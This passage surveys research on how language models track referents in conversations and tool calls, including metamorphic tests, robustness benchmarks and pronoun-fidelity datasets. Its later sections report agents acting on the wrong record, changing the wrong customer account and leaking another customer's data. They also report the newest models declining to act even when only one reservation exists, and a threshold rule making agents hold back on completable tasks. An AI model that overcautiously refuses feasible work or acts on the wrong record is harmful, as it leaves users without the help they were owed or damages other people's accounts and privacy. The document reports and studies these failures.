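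A search query can leave out the antecedent even when the model still has it. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) splits complex questions into conversations whose later turns use phrases like "that person" and "that film". It tests ten language models with seven retrieval methods, which look up passages before the model answers. Splitting the question lowered F1 by an average of 5.1 points when the search query contained all the user's turns, and by 7.1 when it contained only the latest.

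The two-point difference is an imperfect measure of lost reference, because a query with only the latest turn also lacks the other clues in earlier turns. BM25, which matches keywords, showed the opposite pattern, losing 6.5 points with all the turns and 3.6 with only the latest one.

### Metamorphic testing

Li and colleagues tried to keep each question's original meaning so they could reuse its recorded answer. Another approach is to let the meaning change and check whether the model's answers change with it. This applies *metamorphic testing*, which software engineers introduced in 1998 for programs whose correct output is hard to know.

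Metamorphic testing checks a relation between outputs instead of comparing each output with a known answer. Someone testing a program that computes sines may not know the sine of 37.2 degrees, but does know that it must equal the sine of 142.8 degrees. If the program gives two different numbers, it has a bug. The original input is the *seed*, the altered input is the *follow-up*, and the rule that connects their outputs is a *metamorphic relation*.

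*From Untestable to Testable* (2026) gives two language examples of how a change to the input should affect the output. Paraphrasing the input should leave the output the same, while swapping two things in an asymmetrical relation should reverse the relation that the model reports. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) lists 191 such rules, called metamorphic relations. It reports about 560,000 tests using 36 of them and concludes that false alarms remain a major problem.

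Guo and colleagues applied the method to whole conversations in a paper they revised in 2026. They started with 500 conversations from CoQA, in which people ask and answer questions about a short story. They kept the wording of every question and used three basic operations: shuffling the questions, deleting some, and repeating some at random positions. The deletions and repetitions affected 30% of the questions by default.

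Suppose that the story says Alex, who is twelve, won a race and Bob came last. The original questions are "Who won the race?", "How old is he?" and "Who came last?" The pronoun "he" then behaves as follows:

| Operation | New order of questions | Who "he" is |
|---|---|---|
| None | Who won? How old is he? Who came last? | Alex |
| Shuffle | Who came last? Who won? How old is he? | Alex |
| Shuffle | Who won? Who came last? How old is he? | Probably Bob |
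| Delete | How old is he? Who came last? | Unclear |
| Repeat | Who won? How old is he? Who came last? How old is he? | Alex, then probably Bob |

Four derived operations combine the basic ones: shuffle and delete, shuffle and repeat, delete and repeat, and all three. Applying all seven operations to the 500 seeds gave 3,500 test conversations.

As the two shuffles show, the same operation can preserve one link and redirect another. Guo and colleagues therefore decide separately for each question whether its context is still equivalent, meaning that the question still asks for the same fact. Four relations then say what the model should do:

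1. If the context is equivalent, the model's answer should be similar to the original answer in the dataset.
2. If the context is not equivalent, the model's answer should differ from the original answer.
3. Whenever the same question appears in several equivalent contexts, the model's answers should be similar to one another.
4. If the same question appears in an equivalent and a non-equivalent context, the model's two answers should differ.

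Two answers count as "similar" if their vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.6, the threshold that best matched two authors' judgments of 160 answers. Only the third and fourth relations need no known answers, because the first two use the answers in CoQA.

### Deciding whether a question still means the same

To check whether two contexts are equivalent, Guo and colleagues had a language model, gpt-oss-120B, rewrite the question for each one so that it makes sense alone. In their example, "How old is he?" becomes "How old is Alex?" in the original conversation and "How old is Bob?" in the altered one. The same model then answers both rewritten questions. The contexts count as equivalent if

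½ [sim(question 1, question 2) + sim(answer 1, answer 2)] ≥ 0.8.

The check includes the answers because rewrites can differ in harmless ways. For one seed, the two versions were "From where was Guy coming?" and "From where was Guy, who proposed to Virginia Duge, coming?" The similarity score for the questions alone is too low, but the matching answers raise the average. If two different questions have the same answer, the check may wrongly treat the contexts as equivalent, but this mistake is harmless because the expected answer is the same.

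Guo and colleagues compared the check with human labels for 141 questions. Their figures imply that 25 of these questions had a changed context and that the check found 19 of them. It also flagged 5 of the 116 questions whose context had not changed. Overall, it was right for 92.2% of the questions.

They also asked gpt-oss-120B directly whether the target question should get the same answer in both contexts. It was right for 82.3% of the questions, the same accuracy as a program that always answers "same", and it detected only one of the 25 changed contexts. The longer procedure may work better because rewriting the question first forces the language model to identify who "he" is.

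*Ditch the Gold Standard* helps to identify a weakness in the check, which uses the story and the earlier questions but not the model's earlier answers. The reasoning is that an ideal system's answers follow from the questions. But a real system may wrongly answer "Who won the race?" with "Bob", so that "he" in "How old is he?" seems to mean Bob. Under the check, the expected answer would still be Alex's age. This fits one kind of failure that Guo and colleagues describe, in which a model continues from an earlier misunderstanding without correcting it.

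### What the bug counts measure

Guo and colleagues tested six small open models from 2024, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, and GPT-5-nano and GPT-5 from 2025, both at low reasoning effort. They compared MORTAR with two single-turn methods, QAAsker and METAL. QAAsker turns an answered question into new questions. METAL, which found more bugs than QAAsker, changes one question at a time by swapping in synonyms, inserting random words, adding typos or replacing letters with digits.

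| Average over eight systems | QAAsker | METAL | MORTAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test conversations | 1,500 | 2,000 | 3,500 |
| Bugs found | 2,704 | 6,471 | 17,109 |
| Bugs per test conversation | 1.80 | 3.24 | 4.89 |
| Share of checks that found a bug | 27.6% | 26.1% | 30.0% |
| Share of sampled bugs that were real | 49.2% | 60.8% | 75.8% |

A "bug" is one violation of a relation, so a single weakness can produce many bugs. MORTAR found 164% more bugs than METAL in total and 51% more per test conversation (4.89 against 3.24). The gap in the total is larger because MORTAR used 3,500 conversations and METAL used 2,000 (1.75 × 1.51 ≈ 2.64). The figure in the paper's abstract, over 150% more bugs per test case, seems to be a slip, since 4.89 is about 150% of 3.24, not 150% more.

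Even the 51% comes mostly from having more chances to find bugs. The test sets allowed at most 16.3 bugs per conversation with MORTAR and 12.4 with METAL, so MORTAR had 31% more opportunities. An individual MORTAR check was only 15% more likely to find a bug. MORTAR's full advantage is therefore roughly 1.75 × 1.31 × 1.15, and only the last factor suggests that its changes were harder for the models.

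However, the bugs MORTAR reported were more often real. Two authors checked 120 reported bugs from each method, and MORTAR's precision was 15 percentage points higher than METAL's (24.6% in relative terms). With samples of this size, the true gap could plausibly be from about 3 to 27 points.

Some of METAL's false alarms came from bad synonyms. It changed "Who is in charge?" to "World-Health-Organisation is in charge?" because it treated "Who" as the abbreviation WHO. Many of MORTAR's false alarms came from its similarity score. Instead of "In their home", one system answered with a full sentence saying that a couple were found in their home in Texas. The answer was right, but its similarity score was 0.56, just below the threshold.

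Guo and colleagues also counted the seed questions for which only one method found a bug. Excluding questions that a system had already got wrong in the original conversation, these made up 42.3% of MORTAR's questions, compared with 32.9% for QAAsker and 26.9% for METAL. So changing the order of a conversation finds weaknesses that changing the words does not, although MORTAR also had more chances to find a bug with each question.

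### Which bugs come from a lost reference

Guo and colleagues removed one relation at a time and recorded how many bugs disappeared. The losses add up to the total, which makes it possible to work out each relation's share:

| Relation that the model violated | All eight systems | Qwen2-0.5B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Same context, so the original answer should stand | 53% | 72% | 35% |
| 2. Changed context, so the answer should differ from the original | 24% | 8% | 43% |
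| 3. Same context, so the model's answers should agree | 12% | 14% | 6% |
| 4. Same and changed context, so the model's answers should differ | 11% | 6% | 16% |

Only the second and fourth relations apply when a question has lost its reference or gained a new one. Together they account for about 35% of the bugs overall and 59% of GPT-5's. These shares are upper limits on the bugs involving reference, because the two relations also cover other changes in context. For example, if the conversation has just said that Alex can speak French, "Can Bob?" depends on a missing verb phrase, not a pronoun. Guo and colleagues don't count such cases separately from those involving pronouns.

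The other 65% come from questions that, according to the check, still ask for the same fact. In these cases, the model may have made something up or given a needlessly long answer. Some of these bugs may also involve coreference, because the model may have matched a pronoun to the wrong antecedent when the right one was still there but further back.

GPT-5 had more changed-context bugs than the tiny Qwen2-0.5B, about 7,000 against 4,300. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that large models may still struggle with complicated changes of context. That may be true, but the second relation also favors weak models, because it only requires an answer that differs from the original, so a nonsensical reply passes. Qwen2-0.5B got 42% of the original questions wrong, compared with 6% for GPT-5.

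Errors in the equivalence check have the same effect. About one in five of the contexts it labelled as changed had not really changed. A good model would repeat its correct answer for these contexts, and the test would wrongly count that as a bug. The human check of precision doesn't show how often this happens, because it pooled all four relations.

GPT-5 may also have recovered the intended referent from the story, which was always part of its input. If a story has one main character, "How old is he?" has an obvious answer even as the first question. The check also uses the story, so it should accept many of these cases, but it won't accept all. Each system was instructed to reply "unknown" if it didn't know the answer, and whether a sensible guess about "he" counts as a failure depends on how strictly one reads that instruction.

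Deleting questions contributed least to the bug count, although it is the most direct way to remove an antecedent. Without the plain deletions, the count fell by 6.8%, compared with 15.9% for plain shuffling and 17.3% for plain repetition. Deletion leaves fewer questions to check, but shuffling exposed more bugs even per remaining question. A shuffled conversation often provides a wrong antecedent in place of the right one, which may cause more errors than having none, though shuffling also disrupts much else in the conversation.

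At high reasoning effort, GPT-5-nano had only 12.8% fewer bugs than at low effort, while producing about eight times as many tokens.

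## Swapped entities and indirect references in conversations and tool calls

A model is over-sensitive if it changes its answer after an edit to the conversation that leaves the right answer the same, and over-stable if it keeps its answer when the right answer has changed. Niu and Bansal (2018) brought tests for both failures into dialogue research in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*. Their Should-Not-Change tests use edits that mostly keep the meaning, such as paraphrases and small grammar mistakes, while their Should-Change tests alter it, for example by adding "not" to a sentence or swapping one name for another.

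For the name swap, they used DynoNet, a dialogue model from 2017. Two copies of it each had a private list of entries and had to find the one entry that was on both lists. They could send messages or select an entry, and each copy received the other's selections. Niu and Bansal altered the messages in three ways:

| Messages | Tasks completed | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 94% | 16.1 |
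| Names kept, all other words random | 95% | 17.2 |
| All words random | 82% | 22.9 |
| Names replaced with misleading ones | 77% | 24.1 |

DynoNet evidently used only the names in a message. Misleading names did more damage than random words, but the two copies still finished most tasks because they could keep guessing. A model like this is over-stable under any edit that doesn't change the names, so it would treat "I know someone at Google" and "I know nobody at Google" as the same message.

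Niu and Bansal also tested two models that replied to technical questions from Ubuntu users. Negating the first verb in each message made no significant difference to how well the models' replies matched the human ones. That is a bad sign, because the human reply often no longer fits the negated message. As a remedy, they trained the models with an extra penalty:

max(0, M + log P(t | a) − log P(t | s))

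Here *t* is the human reply, *s* the original message, *a* the altered message and *M* a margin of 0.1. The penalty disappears only when the human reply is clearly less probable after the altered message than after the original. With this training, one model's F1 score for technical verbs on negated messages fell from 6.06 to 5.01 out of 100, as intended, while its score on the originals stayed at about 6. The model was therefore poor at the task to begin with.

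### Seven ways to alter a conversation

*PRAGWORLD* (Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues, 2025; presented at AAAI 2026) combines both kinds of test in one benchmark. Each item is a conversation between two people followed by a yes/no question. The conversations come from GRICE, a computer-generated dataset in which people discuss who left which fruit and vegetables in which room, and from CICERO, whose conversations are more natural.

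The benchmark has two parts. For the manual part, Vashistha and colleagues altered conversations by hand and kept only the versions that two of them agreed on, which gave 500 conversations including the originals. For the synthetic part, GPT-4 Turbo wrote new conversations and a program altered them, for a total of 2,114.

The table lists the seven alterations and the accuracy of GPT-3.5 Turbo (a December 2023 version) on the manual part, with separate scores for questions whose correct answer is "yes" and those whose correct answer is "no".

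| Alteration | Example | "Yes" questions | "No" questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 60.4% | 92.5% |
| Variable swap | "Oranges" and "watermelons" trade places | 37.5% | 92.3% |
| Variable substitution | "Watermelons" becomes "oranges" | 50.9% | 98.0% |
| Quantity change | "Two are there" becomes "Three are there" | 48.5% | 87.5% |
| Quantifier change | "All grapefruits" becomes "Some grapefruits" | 53.8% | 88.5% |
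| Negation | "He didn't" becomes "He did" | 52.4% | 100% |
| Logical connective change | "Apples and oranges" becomes "apples or oranges" | 75.0% | 100% |
| Inconsistent data | A birthday cake now changes color when people clap | 80.0% | 90.9% |

Swap and substitution are the two changes that alter what a referring expression refers to. In one GRICE conversation, the first speaker asks, "Did you leave the oranges in the garage?" and the second replies, "I left the watermelons there." The first speaker then asks whether Noah left "them" there, and the answer is "He didn't."

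| Version | First question | Reply | Did the second speaker leave oranges there? | Most likely meaning of "them" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Oranges? | Watermelons | No | The oranges |
| Substitution | Oranges? | Oranges | Yes | The oranges |
| Swap | Watermelons? | Oranges | Yes | The watermelons |

The second speaker only implies the "no" in the original. They never deny leaving oranges, but someone who had left both would normally say so.

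The swap also changes the meaning of a later, unedited turn. In the original, "He didn't" means that Noah left no oranges. After the swap, it means that he left no watermelons, and the conversation no longer indicates whether he left oranges. If the expected answer to "Did Noah leave oranges in the garage?" were still "no", the test would mark a guess as correct.

A swap doesn't always change the answer. If the question is about strawberries in the backyard, it makes no difference which fruit is in the garage. Where possible, the program that built the synthetic part swaps two names that are not the focus of the conversation, so that the answer stays the same. Those swaps can detect over-sensitivity but not over-stability.

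### Robust accuracy

Robust accuracy gives a model credit for an item only if it answers the original and every altered version correctly. With N items, and c equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, it is

R = (1/N) Σᵢ (cᵢ₀ × cᵢ₁ × … × cᵢₘ),

where version 0 is the original and the others are the altered versions. The table shows results for five of the 14 models on the manual part. All 14 date from 2023 or 2024, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

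| Model | Original | Altered | Answer should flip | Answer should stay | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 71.4% | 70.9% | 71.9% | 69.2% | 42.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.1% | 53.2% | 63.3% | 48.4% | 20.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.5% | 72.1% | 74.8% | 70.3% | 49.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 78.6% | 76.4% | 78.4% | 74.7% | 55.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7% | 80.3% | 81.3% | 79.1% | 61.2% |

GPT-3.5 was almost as accurate on the altered conversations as on the originals (70.9% against 71.4%). Its robust accuracy is only 42.9%, mainly because that measure requires a right answer on every version of a question. The percentages are consistent with 98 original questions and about four altered versions of each. If GPT-3.5 had been right 71% of the time and its errors had been independent, it would have got all five versions right for only about 18% of the questions. Its actual score is much higher,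 so its errors were concentrated in certain conversations.

GPT-3.5's answers were still unstable. It answered 70 of the 98 originals correctly, but got at least one altered version wrong for 28 of those 70. However, adding more versions of each item can lower robust accuracy but can't raise it, so scores from tests with different numbers of versions aren't comparable.

The flip and stay columns seem to measure over-stability and over-sensitivity, but a preference for one answer can distort both. Llama 3.2 3B got 98.7% of the "no" questions right and only 17.0% of the "yes" questions, so it was answering "no" almost regardless of the conversation. It nevertheless did better where the answer should flip (63.3%) than where it should stay (48.4%), probably because more of the flips ended in "no". To separate the two failures, one would have to compare each pair of answers:

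- over-sensitivity = P(the model's answer changes | the right answer stays the same)
- over-stability = P(the model's answer stays the same | the right answer changes)

A model can also gain robust accuracy by always giving the same answer if few of the alterations change the correct answer. On the synthetic part, Llama 3.2 1B answered 95.1% of the "no" questions and 22.2% of the "yes" questions correctly, but its robust accuracy was still 47.8%.

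### How many of the errors involve reference

Of GPT-3.5's 145 errors, 57 (39%) were on questions that ask whether somebody is sure of something, such as "is Lucas sure about where the apples are?" The 500 questions include 90 of this type, and GPT-3.5 got all 33 with the answer "no" right and all 57 with the answer "yes" wrong. These errors have more to do with judging a speaker's confidence than with tracking where the fruit is. Without the "sure" questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy would have been 78.5% instead of 71.0%.

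The low score for variable swaps may therefore be partly due to a larger share of "sure" questions in the swapped conversations. The synthetic part has no "sure" questions, and swaps had a smaller effect there. GPT-3.5's accuracy was about five points lower on swapped conversations than on unaltered ones, for both "yes" and "no" questions. Substitution lowered accuracy by one to three points. Swaps were still the hardest alteration in the synthetic part, so they probably cause some errors themselves.

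Vashistha and colleagues also checked 200 of the GRICE questions for pronouns. GPT-3.5 was right on 47 of the 71 questions that required resolving a pronoun or similar expression (66%) and on 72 of the other 129 (56%). This result does not support the idea that pronouns were the main problem. Pronouns are unlikely to have made the questions easier, so the two groups must differ in other ways. Vashistha and colleagues describe the 57 errors in the second group as misinterpreted referents, but 57 is the total number of wrong answers in that group, whatever their kind.

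Vashistha and colleagues cut 15 of the conversations into progressively longer pieces and asked 364 simple questions about the people and objects in them. GPT-3.5 answered 86.0% correctly and Llama 3.1 8B answered 85.2%, so failure to retain the conversation does not alone explain the models' errors.

### Layers that lower accuracy

Vashistha and colleagues looked for causes inside the models by switching off the MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately, in one layer at a time. They called a layer useful if accuracy fell and harmful if it rose. In Phi-3.5-mini, a small model from 2024, they classed layers 2, 9 and 16 as useful and seven others as harmful.

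The harmful layers mattered most for changes between "and" and "or" and least for variable swaps, so they explain little about swapped referents. The labels are also uncertain, because any rise in accuracy, however small, makes a layer "harmful", and testing every layer in a model is likely to produce a few small rises by chance.

Ordinary fine-tuning (further training on examples of a task) had a clearer effect. Vashistha and colleagues fine-tuned eight small models on the synthetic part and tested them on the manual part. Robust accuracy rose for all eight, from 49.0% to 59.2% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 20.4% to 49.0% for Llama 3.2 3B. This brought the 8B model close to Llama 3.3 70B without fine-tuning. Much of the 3B model's gain came from answering "yes" more often. Its accuracy rose from 17.0% to 63.9% on "yes" questions but fell from 98.7% to 87.4% on "no" questions.

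They then added two terms to the training loss, based on the layer analysis:

L = L_CE + α·L_amplify + β·L_suppress

L_CE is the usual loss for predicting the next token. L_amplify is low when a small classifier can read the right answer from each useful layer, and L_suppress grows with the size of the harmful layers' outputs. In practice, each training run used only one of these two extra terms. After either kind of training, switching off any single layer of Qwen2.5 7B lowered its accuracy, so no layer still counted as harmful. This shows that the model used its layers differently, but it doesn't show that the model answered more questions correctly.

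### From a phrase to a stored value

Booking systems have a harder job than answering yes/no questions, where a guess is right half the time, because they must turn a phrase into an exact value that a database can use. In dialogue state tracking, a program called a tracker keeps a list of slots, such as the day of a train journey, and fills them in from the conversation. *Know Thy Strengths* (Cho, Sankar and colleagues, 2021) introduced CheckDST, a set of tests for trackers, and ran it on five trackers from 2020 and 2021, using conversations from MultiWOZ, a dataset about booking trains, restaurants and similar services. The main score, joint goal accuracy, counts a turn as correct only if every slot is right.

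The entity test scrambles the letters of names in both the conversation and the expected answer. If "Cambridge" becomes "mbadgceir" in the user's request, the tracker should write "mbadgceir" in the slot. A turn counts only if the tracker is right both before and after the change, so this is robust accuracy with a single altered version. Paraphrases are scored the same way.

| Tracker | How it fills slots | All turns | Turns that need coreference | Original and scrambled names | Original and paraphrase |
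|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TripPy | Mostly copies from the text | 62.3% | 37.0% | 16.5% | 36.2% |
| ConvBERT-DG | Mostly copies from the text | 62.0% | 36.6% | 16.2% | 35.9% |
| BART-DST | Generates the value | 52.5% | 25.5% | 9.8% | 43.0% |
| SOLOIST | Generates the value | 54.8% | 30.4% | 10.7% | 44.5% |
| MUPPET-DST | Generates the value | 54.9% | 29.9% | 7.8% | 45.4% |

The trackers that copy did better with scrambled names, and the ones that generate did better with paraphrases. A tracker that generates values can write a familiar name from training instead of the one the user gave. With scrambled names, between 19% and 32% of the names that these trackers produced did not appear in the conversation. TripPy and ConvBERT-DG never invented a name, yet they still failed on more than four fifths of the turns. A copied value always comes from the conversation, but it can still be the wrong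 one. Scrambled names are also a harsh test, because real users would not give a departure point like "mbadgceir". Unfamiliar but plausible place names might have caused fewer errors.

The coreference column covers requests like one for a train "on the same day as the restaurant booking". If the user has booked the restaurant for Tuesday, the tracker must store "Tuesday" for the train. All five trackers scored between 24 and 27 points lower on such turns than on turns in general. Part of that gap probably comes from the number of slots rather than from coreference, because a request that refers back to one booking while making another involves more slots, and a single wrong slot makes the whole turn wrong.

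### Direct and indirect answers

*HammerBench* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) provides the matched comparison that CheckDST lacks. It simulates a phone assistant that asks the user for missing details and fills in a function call, a structured command with named arguments that another program carries out. In some conversations, the user answers with an indirect phrase instead of a literal value. Wang and colleagues call these phrases pronouns, but many are longer.

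In one example, the user wants to share a traffic violation and the assistant asks for the license plate. The user answers, "The license plate number mentioned in the notebook". The model also receives the text of a note about a car with the plate PDX-1234, so the correct value is "PDX-1234".

The score here is the progress rate, k/n, where k is the number of correct turns before the first error and n is the total number of turns. A model that makes its first mistake in the fourth of five turns scores 60%. The direct and indirect versions contain the same requests.

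| Model | Direct answers | Indirect answers | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.4% | 66.3% | 8.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76.6% | 68.6% | 8.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72.6% | 63.5% | 9.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 65.9% | 59.6% | 6.4 |
| Hammer2.1 7B | 60.6% | 46.3% | 14.3 |

Wang and colleagues tested ten models, and all of them did worse with indirect answers, losing between 4.2 and 14.3 points. Hammer2.1, a small model built for function calling, lost the most. The large general models from 2024 lost between six and nine points.

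The loss may not come entirely from failing to find the referent, because the indirect version also adds a note full of irrelevant details. Wang and colleagues give an example in which a user wants to share a taxi ride and says that the time is in a Facebook message. The model finds the right time, "yesterday evening at 8pm", but it also takes the word "Facebook" from the reference and enters it as the way to share the ride, which the user never asked for.

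A fairer control would give the direct answer and the same note together. *When Context Changes* (2026) uses a related control when testing whether outdated values mislead a model. One version of each dialogue replaces the old value with neutral text that has the same number of words and is in the same place, so a difference in length can't explain the result.

### When the user changes a value

When a user changes their mind, the dialogue history contains both the old value and the new one. For example, a user may ask for a hotel in the north and then decide on the south. *Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026) studies such updates in eight open models with 7 to roughly 70 billion parameters. The experiments cover changed values rather than pronouns, but the model must similarly choose between two earlier mentions.

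One of their tests measures over-stability more directly than PragWorld does. It uses pairs of dialogues that contain the same two candidate values and differ only in a final cue that shows which value is current. A model gets credit for a pair only if it chooses correctly in both dialogues. Always choosing the same value would score 0%, and random guessing would score 25%. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 2.7%, so the cue almost never changed its choice in the right way. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 72.1%.

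Dokme and Heck also found that the user's earlier mention of an outdated value causes some of the errors. After a model had put an outdated value in a database query, they blocked its access to the place where the user had first given that value. This corrected 17 of 28 errors (61%) for the Qwen model and 47 of 121 (39%) for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Blocking random or unrelated text corrected only 7% to 11%.

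They then built a small controller that edits the model's query before it reaches the database. Averaged over five models, the share of exactly correct queries rose from 31.8% to 62.1%, and the share of completed tasks from 27.2% to 37.1%. Most of the improvement came from restoring details that the model had left out. The controller restored the right value 83.3% of the time when the model seemed to have it but omitted it, but only 13.1% of the time when the model favored the value from a competing mention.

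### How a wrong referent becomes a wrong action

An agent is a language model that can use tools, which are programs that search records, send messages or change accounts. In an example from *Semantic Anchoring in Agentic Memory* (2025), a user says, "Move her clinic appointment to Friday". The agent has to decide who "her" means, find that person's record, pick out the appointment and pass its identifier to the scheduling tool with the new day. The tool never receives the word "her". If the agent chose the wrong person, the identifier is still valid, so the tool moves that person's appointment and nothing in the call looks like an error.

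If a question-answering system misreads a pronoun, the user can question the answer, but an agent that makes the same mistake may have canceled or deleted something before the user notices. Memory systems can also introduce mistakes. *Semantic Anchoring in Agentic Memory* describes a failure in which a system merged a long chain of pronouns into a single coreference chain and then retrieved a guest's preferences when the user meant someone else.

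Babu and Indukuri (2026), in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, write an action as

a = ⟨t, B, x⟩,

where *t* is the tool, *B* is the set of records that the agent has chosen for the user's phrases, and *x* holds the other arguments. An entity binding failure is an action with the right *t* and the wrong *B*, such as emailing the wrong Alex. They tested five models, including versions of Claude and Amazon Nova, on 60 invented office tasks. The models never chose the wrong tool, but with four of the six methods they acted on the wrong record in 24% to 26% of runs.

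That rate is a poor guide to everyday use. With these four methods, the instructions told the models to act, but five of the tasks had no single right answer, so any action on them counted as wrong. The published percentages imply that 65 of the simplest method's 78 errors came from these five tasks and eight calendar tasks. With that method, all five models got every calendar task wrong. When every model chooses the same event, the instruction itself may have favored it.

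The remaining two methods let the agent ask a question or decline to act. One of them permits an action only if the best candidate has a high enough score and a clear lead over the next best:

s(best) > τ and s(best) − s(second) > δ

Babu and Indukuri implemented this rule with prompts instead of calculated scores. It eliminated actions on the wrong record, but the share of completed tasks fell from 74.0% to 31.7%. Only 8.3% of runs involved a task with no right answer, so in the other 60% the agent held back although the information it needed was available. Babu and Indukuri report no unnecessary questions, but counted these only on tasks with one plausible record.

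Wrong argument values are also common when users speak to an agent. In *From Text to Voice* (2026), they made up 57.2% of failures for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and 54.3% for GPT-Realtime 1.5. Those figures include misheard words, so only some of the failures can be errors of reference.

### When the lookup hides a second match

An agent's choice of referent also depends on what its tools return. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on requests such as canceling "the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" when two reservations matched the name equally well. The action was irreversible, so the right response was to ask which one the user meant. The study covered 36 earlier agents and three of the newest models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The table shows how often the agents acted without asking.

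| What the search returned | Earlier agents | Newest models |
|---|---|---|
| One reservation, the only match | 80% | 96–100% |
| The first of two, with no sign of another | 79% | 93–100% |
| The first of two, with the limit stated only in the tool's description | 84% | 38–81% |
| The first of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| The first of two, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
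| Both reservations | 20% | 0% |

Most of the earlier agents could report the count when Zhao and colleagues asked about it separately, but many still canceled the reservation shown to them. The 18 agents that acted reliably when there was only one match also acted in 65% of runs despite a count of two. This rose to 78% when the user's request ended with the false assurance "There is only one flight reservation for Sophia Silva".

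When the search gave a count, the newest models always opened the second record and then never acted. A vague note also made them cautious, but they were almost as cautious when only one reservation existed. That is too cautious if the aim is to cancel the user's flight.

With no sign of a second match, even the newest models nearly always acted. Zhao and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable in the strict case, where nothing the agent can read differs between a situation with one matching record and one with two. The agent must then act without first asking a question equally often in both. The fault lies with the search tool, because the agent's input is the same in both situations. The agent looks over-stable because the right response changed and its behavior did not.

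To measure the harm in a more realistic setting, Zhao and colleagues altered tau-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers of an online store. They added a second customer with the same name and zip code as the customer making the request. The original search tool returns only the first match. The table covers 13 earlier agents and a simulated user who knows their own street address. A leak means the agent revealed details from the other customer's account.

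| Search tool | Changed the wrong account | Leaked the other customer's data | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one matching customer exists | – | – | 66.0% |
| Returns the first match, which is the other customer | 25.8% | 92.0% | 11.8% |
| Returns both matches | 4.2% | 30.1% | 54.9% |
| Returns both, with the street partly hidden | 0.9% | 7.6% | 64.5% |
| Returns an account only if the street matches | 0% | 0% | 66.5% |

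Two of the newest models also changed the wrong account in about one conversation in five when the original tool returned the other customer first. Returning both matches helped, but agents often read both profiles to tell them apart and then revealed something from the wrong one. With part of the street hidden, they tended to give the user both addresses to choose from. This revealed the name of the other customer's street in nearly two thirds of the conversations where that could happen.

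The street check avoids both problems because the agent never receives the other customer's record. Its two zeros follow from that design and from the user being truthful. The informative result is that the check did not lower the completion rate. It would not stop an impostor who knew the address, and Zhao and colleagues say a real system would still need to verify the user's identity.

A clarifying question helps only if the answer can distinguish between the candidates. In the retail test, the two newest models changed the wrong account 14 times after raising a doubt about it. Ten of these changes followed an answer that fitted both accounts, and none followed an answer that singled out the right one.

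## How models choose between competing referents

Language models mix up people even when the text makes clear who is who, and one extra sentence about somebody else can be enough to cause the error. *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs* (Gautam, Bingert and colleagues, 2024) measured this with RUFF, a dataset of more than five million short texts that are not dialogues. Each text makes clear which person a sentence is about, and the model has to supply the pronoun, which is the reverse of resolving one.

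### One extra sentence

One item begins, "The accountant had just eaten a big meal so her stomach was full." In the last sentence, someone asks the accountant about "___ charges for preparing tax returns", and the model should fill the blank with "her".

Gautam and colleagues then insert up to five sentences about a second person who uses a different pronoun. In this item, the second person is a taxpayer who "needed coffee because their day had started very early". Taxpayers don't charge for preparing tax returns, so the blank still refers to the accountant and the answer is "her".

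The model fills the blank with "his", "her", "their" or "xyr", the possessive of the newer gender-neutral pronoun "xe". For most models, Gautam and colleagues tried each word in the blank and took the most probable version as the answer. A wrong answer can hint at why the model erred, because "their" repeats the taxpayer's pronoun and "his" is what many models would choose from the last sentence alone.

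The 37 models, all now old, came from nine families, including BERT and Llama 2. Adding one sentence lowered their accuracy by an average of 34 percentage points. Two people who each completed 600 items got 99.8% right.

High accuracy on items without the extra sentence is weak evidence that a model keeps track of people. A program that always copied the most recent pronoun would score 100% on those items but 0% on items with one extra sentence, because the second person never shares the first person's pronoun. A program that always copied the first pronoun would score 100% on both, so Gautam and colleagues advise against training on RUFF.

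The effect of adding more sentences depended on the type of model. Llama 2, OPT and Pythia, which generate text from left to right as chat models do, got steadily worse. BERT and its relatives, which use the words on both sides of a blank, did worst with one extra sentence and then partly recovered. With five extra sentences, MosaicBERT (137 million parameters) was right 87% of the time, while Llama 2 (70 billion) was right 37% of the time. Gautam and colleagues suggest that training a model to predict the next word may encourage it to rely on recent text.

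The error analysis fits this explanation. Among the left-to-right models, the share of errors that repeated the second person's pronoun rose with each added sentence, to just under 85%. Larger models generally made more errors of this kind and fewer that matched their guess without context. These shares exclude errors that both causes would explain equally well.

German is a harder test of the same idea because the noun shows which pronoun to use. A female vet is "die Tierärztin", which calls for "sie" (she) even if no earlier sentence has introduced her. *GRUFF* (Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam, 2026) tested seven models on a German version of RUFF. All seven were almost perfect with masculine and feminine nouns when the text mentioned nobody else, but sentences about another person still lowered accuracy sharply. Llama 3.3 70B, the newest general model in the test, repeated the other person's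 pronoun in 72% of its errors with one such sentence and 84% with five, even though a noun in the same sentence as the blank showed the right pronoun.

### When no pronoun is correct

One person's pronoun can also sway a model's choice of pronoun for another person whose pronoun the text doesn't establish. Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, used sentences like "The mechanic called to inform the customer that BLANK had completed the repair." Nothing shows the mechanic's gender, so "he" and "she" are equally acceptable. In some versions, an earlier sentence about the same two people used a masculine or feminine pronoun for the customer but none for the mechanic.

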